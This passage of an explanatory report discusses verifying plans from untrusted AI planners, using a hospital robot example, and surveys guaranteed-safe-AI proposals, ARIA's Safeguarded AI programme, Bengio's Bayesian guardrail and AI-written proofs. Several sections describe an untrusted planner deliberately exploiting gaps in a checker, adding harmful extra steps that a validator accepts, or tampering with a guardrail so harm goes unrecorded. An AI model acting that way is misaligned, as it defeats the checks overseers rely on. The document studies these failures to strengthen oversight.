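In the first floor-tile task, minimizing changes reduced the side effects from six to two but blocked a goal that could still be achieved after the ordinary plan, so the number of changes is a poor measure of harm. All the methods took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning, and adding irrelevant objects to the storage task made them even slower.

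The result of the check also depends on what the hospital chooses to protect. Suppose it protects the goal "a dose is at the patient's bedside in intensive care". After the robot has emptied the cupboard, a nurse can still walk to the pharmacy for another dose, so the goal remains possible and the robot's plan passes, even though the patient may not be able to wait that long. Klassen and colleagues also describe plans that protect other agents' plans as well as their goals. Checking for this would catch the problem, because the nurse planned to take the dose from the cupboard and no longer can.

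We can't rely on an untrusted planner to use any of these methods, but a validator could require the result they are meant to produce. It could simulate the nurse's usual plan from the final state of the robot's plan and reject the robot's plan if the nurse's fails. If a protected goal has no fixed plan, the robot's planner could supply a plan for it as a certificate that the goal is still achievable.

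Someone still has to list the goals and plans worth protecting. Klassen and colleagues note that their method covers only what others can do immediately after the plan ends, so it would miss delayed effects such as a drug spoiling overnight. It also leaves out anyone acting at the same time as the robot. They also warn that a planner could use the method to maximize interference with other people instead of minimizing it.

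These methods may become more important. Domain models written by hand for one task often have no facts that could represent a side effect, but models learned from data may have many more. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that incomplete goals could then become an important problem for planners of this kind.

### Asking people about unlisted effects

A program can list every change that the goal didn't ask for, and a person can then judge which ones matter. For the six-step plan, the list has only two items: the robot has moved to the ward, and the intensive-care cupboard is empty. A pharmacist would probably object to the empty cupboard at once, but a porter might not know that it mattered.

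Asking about every unlisted effect takes up people's attention. If the hospital runs 100 deliveries a day and each has 13 unlisted effects, somebody has to answer 1,300 questions a day. The program could remember earlier answers, so that nobody has to approve the robot's location twice. But a remembered answer can go out of date. For example, emptying the cupboard may be fine on a day when intensive care has no patients, but not on a day when it does.

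Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the robot can keep making things better if people can revise the goal at regular intervals and three conditions hold: the goal always includes the attributes that currently matter most, the robot doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and it doesn't waste resources. Without the last condition, people can't guarantee a better result than they would get by switching the robot off immediately. That is a serious limitation with an untrusted planner, which might well waste resources.

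Neth objects that people use incomplete goals because they can't measure everything that matters, so they may not know which attributes to add next. He suggests a more modest rule of stopping as soon as things seem to be getting worse, which requires only a rough sense of whether they are. This is too late for harm that a single plan can do, such as taking the last dose, but it could work for harm that builds up over many plans if somebody is watching.

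### Searching for valid but unsafe plans

The hospital could also look for harmful plans before a planner finds them. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, search a domain model for a plan that reaches the goal and breaks a safety property along the way. If *p* is the property and *g* is the goal, they look for a trace that satisfies:

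```
◇¬p ∧ ◇g
```

They also change the model so that no action is possible once the goal is true.

Shrinah and Eder use the example of a diver who has to photograph a place in an underwater cave and return to the surface. The safety property is that the diver must never be stranded in the cave without a full oxygen tank. A search that ignores the goal finds a plan in which the diver swims in with one tank and can't get back. This plan is unsafe, but a sound planner would never return it because it doesn't reach the goal. When Shrinah and Eder also required the plan to reach the goal, neither of the two programs they used found an unsafe plan.

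The method covers one goal at a time, and the search can use a lot of memory. In their experiments, Shrinah and Eder kept the models to about a million states to fit the search in 10 GB. They also assume that the planner never adds unnecessary steps and stops when it reaches the goal. An untrusted planner might violate both assumptions. For example, it could have the robot deliver the dose and then park in front of a fire exit, and a validator would accept this plan because the dose is still in the ward at the end.

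Somebody also has to write down the safety property first. Adding it to the specification and checking each plan against it then takes less computation than the search. The search is more useful for testing whether a suspected gap is real. If a pharmacist wonders whether the robot could ever take the last dose from intensive care, the search can produce a plan that does so, and staff can see what rule is missing.

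### Human review and the value of a partial check

People who read the accepted plans have to catch whatever the other remedies miss. They know many things that no specification includes, but they have trouble following long plans, which was one reason for using a validator. If 90% of proposals are good and the validator lets through 1% of the bad ones, a reviewer has to read about 900 good plans for each bad one and could easily stop paying attention.

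Despite these worries, a partial check still removes real errors. With the worse of the two planners above, the checker cuts the number of bad plans from 990 to about 10, even though half of the plans it accepts are bad. Similarly, running VAL on Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans would have kept users from acting on the invalid ones, although VAL does not check for side effects.

The reply is convincing for accidental errors. It is weaker if the hospital relaxes its other precautions because it has a checker. Suppose a planner proposes 100 bad plans, and a reviewer would catch 80% of whatever bad plans reach them. These are the numbers of bad plans that would get through:

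| Precaution | Accidental errors, of which the checker misses 1% | Plans aimed at gaps in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer only | 20 | 20 |
| Checker only | 1 | 100 |
| Checker and reviewer | 0.2 | 20 |

Replacing the reviewer with the checker is a clear improvement if the planner's errors are accidental, but it lets five times as many bad plans through if the planner deliberately exploits gaps in what the checker tests. The hospital might not see this danger in its records in time, because the checker would have performed very well if the planner had made only accidental errors so far.

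## Proposals to extend plan checking to general-purpose AI

Some researchers want to put general-purpose AI systems behind a checker. As in plan validation, people would trust the checker instead of the system it checks, but the checker would need a far larger model of the world and far more ambitious rules. The hospital robot has five possible actions, so a member of staff could read its whole domain model in a few minutes. A general-purpose system might both write software and design drugs, and nobody has a PDDL file that covers such a range of tasks.

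### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three parts produce the guarantee, and each has a counterpart in an ordinary plan validator:

| Part | Counterpart in the hospital | What gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| World model, which describes how the AI's outputs change the world | Domain model | It has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, including effects on people |
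| Safety specification, which defines acceptable effects | Goal and constraints | Words like "harm" have no agreed formal definition |
| Verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model | Validator | It may have to cover everything the AI could ever do, instead of one finished plan |

The verifier's guarantee can be a proof that the AI never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a weaker guarantee, an estimate that approaches such a limit as the verifier does more computation. The verifier may check the AI itself or only its outputs. Checking only the outputs is closer to plan validation and, like plan validation, works even if the AI is a neural network that nobody understands.

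Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Specifications run from level 0 (none) to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. The hospital's rule about the ward door is at about level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, and strong guarantees need at least level 8. A proved validator's acceptance would count as level 9, because it establishes that the plan breaks no rule in the domain model. Plan validation is therefore already near the top of the verifier scale, and most of the improvement still needed is in the specification and the world model.

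Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows the value of theory, but an engineer can predict the load on a bridge much better than anyone can predict what people will do with a chatbot's advice.

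### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has backed this idea with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 with David Dalrymple as its first director. He wanted to show that powerful AI could do useful work in areas like energy networks and clinical trials while a "gatekeeper" let through only what came with a mathematical guarantee. If that worked, governments might agree to require gatekeepers for powerful AI.

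The programme had three parts. The first would build languages and tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second would give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop AI that could use those tools. The third would test the results in real industries. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were to work on this third part.

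ARIA cancelled the £18 million part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed, and redirected the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen no applicant.

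In 2026, ARIA made a second change. It dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and moved the programme's focus to cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish, according to the programme's home page, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme had set out to show that companies could deploy powerful AI more safely than by opening it to everyone as a chatbot, but by 2026 companies had already made high-risk models openly available.

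Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the programme's new aims in May 2026. It now seeks to make society more resilient by having AI agents produce software and other systems with proofs attached. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The change of purpose is considerable, because a proved firewall protects a power station against attackers who use AI but doesn't restrict what a powerful AI may do elsewhere.

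In early December 2026 the programme had two parts, tools and applications, and was due to end in late 2027. ARIA had just chosen eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million in total, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Under ARIA's published funding rules, teams must state which attacks their proofs cover, and a separate team then tries to break what they have built.

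The results so far are preliminary. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The best evidence for the new direction comes from an older American military programme, HACMS, in which formally verified software on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board, withstood sustained attacks by testers. ARIA said it changed its plans because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so the changes don't show that gatekeepers can't work. However, the programme has given up the large demonstration in physical industries that might have shown whether they do.

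### Refusing an action when the risk might be too high

A proof of safety needs a world model that people trust. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a safety check that assumes nobody knows which model is right. The system considers many theories of how the world works and gives each a probability, which rises or falls depending on how well the theory predicts the data. Before an AI agent acts, the system makes a cautious estimate of the chance of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a set limit.

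Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. Averaging their opinions could drown out that person's warning. Always believing the most pessimistic member would be safe, but some members' theories are much less plausible than others', and a member with a far-fetched theory could veto almost anything. They therefore weight each prediction of harm by the plausibility of the theory behind it.

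Suppose the hospital's robot is about to give a patient two drugs that nobody has combined before, and the system has three theories:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drugs don't interact | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| They interact in some patients | 9% | 20% | 1.8% |
| They interact in most patients | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

The products add up to an average risk of about 2.8%. For the cautious estimate, the system uses the 20% predicted by the second theory, because that theory has the largest product. If the hospital refuses any action with more than a 5% chance of harm, the robot could go ahead under the average but not under the cautious estimate.

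The reason this works takes only a few lines. Let *P* be the probability of a theory and *h* the chance of harm it predicts. Call the cautious theory *C* and the true one *T*. Since *C* has the largest product:

```
P(C) × h(C) ≥ P(T) × h(T)
```

With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one, so *P*(*T*) is at least as large as *P*(*C*). From that point on, the inequality can hold only if *h*(*C*) is at least as large as *h*(*T*), so the cautious estimate is never below the true risk.

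This argument holds only if the true theory is on the list from the start, with a probability above zero, and the observations are independent samples from one unchanging process. It also doesn't establish how much data is enough. If the third theory in the table is true, the real risk is 90%, and the 20% estimate will be far too low until more evidence arrives.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions change what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues give a second version of the bound for that case, but it holds only with a certain probability, and raising that probability makes the estimate more pessimistic. Computing the exact probability of every theory is also impractical, so a real system would have to approximate, and the theorem doesn't cover approximation errors.

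The method's main attraction is that it doesn't require anyone to write a formal safety rule. It does require data about which outcomes are harmful, and Bengio and colleagues leave collecting that data to future work. They also describe how an agent might tamper with the guardrail by steering towards states in which harm occurs but the system records that it didn't.

Yoshua Bengio now leads LawZero, a non-profit launched in June 2025 to build such a guardrail. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) describes its planned "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely an agent's action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the central component, the Predictor, learns only to model the world accurately. Its developers don't train it to please users or to act, because they think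 such training gives current models goals that nobody intended.

According to The Logic, LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that companies could attach to their existing models. In 2026 LawZero published a formal safety case, which concludes that the honesty that makes its system useful also makes deception extremely unlikely. If the argument is right, it removes the worry that a language model used as a checker might side with the planner. But an honest predictor can still be wrong, and an untrusted planner could exploit its errors.

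### No adequate model of people or bodies

Critics doubt that anybody can build a world model good enough for a general-purpose AI. One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment, which would need a model of the human body. Nobody has one that could support a proof about a new treatment. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to measure. They also admit that an accurate model of human behaviour would be an artificial general intelligence.

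They reply that the verifier doesn't have to predict people. The world model can list everything a person might do, and the verifier can require the plan to be safe in every case, much as the driving checker did with other cars. This works when people's possible actions are few and mostly harmless. But suppose the hospital's model allows a nurse to unlock the ward door at any time. No plan that leaves the drug in the ward can pass, because the nurse might unlock the door afterwards. To approve such a plan, the hospital has to assume that nurses won't do this, so the guarantee holds only if they don't.

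The problem is worse for a chatbot. A person might react to almost any message by doing something dangerous, so a verifier that allowed for every reaction would block nearly every message. To let useful messages through, the verifier would need a model of human behaviour to estimate which reactions are likely, but it was supposed to work without one.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that accurate models of the world must be possible, because the AI systems people fear most, those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, would need them. This is a good answer to the objection that the world is too chaotic to model. It helps less with building the verifier, because people may be unable to read the AI's model. The AI also needs to predict only the consequences of its chosen plan, whereas the verifier has to recognise every harmful plan.

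### Specifications as hard as the original problem

A second objection is that anybody who could write a complete safety specification would already have solved most of the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on countless facts about that person. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. A measurable stand-in for harm would have the same weakness as other incomplete goals.

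The most convincing reply is to begin with tasks that need only a simple specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. A verifier could check these without a definition of harm. But a synthesiser that refuses every pathogen on a list could still make a dangerous one that isn't on it.

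They also suggest conservative rules, which must forbid all dangerous actions but may also forbid some safe ones. For example, a rule could require that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. That might suit a system that only proves theorems, but not a hospital delivery robot, which has to influence the world to do its job.

AI could also help to write the rules by proposing specifications, criticising them, or finding cases in which two candidates give different answers, as Acar and Goldweber's method does for translated rules. But an untrusted AI could propose two specifications with the same gap, and comparing them would not reveal it. Ammann considers it unresolved how much AI can help people with this work, which depends on how reliable and well-aligned the AI is.

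Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. That is fair, but it doesn't make such a statement any easier to write.

### Guarantees that hold only inside the model

Even a perfect proof covers only what the world model includes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs about the software did not cover.

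One response is to include the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that an AI is safe for *n* steps, and the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the AI will be safe in the real world with a probability of at least:

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If ε is 0.1%, this gives 99.5% for a plan of five steps but only 37% for an agent that takes 1,000. To get 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Somebody also has to estimate ε, and the estimate has to hold for the steps the AI chooses, even if the AI looks for the model's mistakes.

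The other response is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down. People can then argue about them, and a monitor can compare them with sensor readings and switch to a backup when an assumption fails. This seems right, and it is an advantage over a neural network, whose assumptions are unstated. The advantage shrinks as the model grows, because no one person could check every assumption in a model of a national health service.

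### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024, finding the proofs also looked like a serious obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees took a lot of specialised work even for fairly simple properties of software, and hoped that AI might eventually do that work. That has largely happened, at least in mathematics.

On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus that was still open in most dimensions. OpenAI had a version in the proof language Lean the next day and released both on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Lean's small kernel checked every step, so people could accept the result without trusting the model. Proof-carrying code and planning certificates use the same arrangement, but few people expected it to work on such a difficult problem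 so soon.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of formal code in 11 days in September 2026, and that by November the same job took 30 hours. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. If AI can formalise mathematics on this scale, a hospital could reasonably demand certificates that would once have been too expensive to produce. Dalrymple said in his 2025 interview that it is much harder for an AI system to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

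As with planning certificates, though, the checker establishes only the formal statement. In early December 2026, OpenAI published a Lean proof that refutes the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a certain kind of space must be an ordinary sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the checked theorem concerns a single counterexample, while the accompanying papers claim infinitely many. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted "the proof" could easily assume that it had checked the larger result.

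Nobody has yet worded the claim "this plan will not harm the patients" exactly enough to prove it, and even a model that is excellent at proving theorems can't find a proof until somebody supplies that wording. Mathematicians had decades to agree on the exact wording of the local smoothing conjecture, and its truth doesn't depend on nurses, doors or the reliability of a sensor. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will have to rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of ARIA's programme is now developing tools to help people review those specifications and assumptions.

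A specification for a general-purpose AI might run to thousands of pages, and people would have to check all of them. By contrast, nobody needs to read the 13 million lines about Fermat's Last Theorem, because the theorem fits on one line and the kernel checks the rest.
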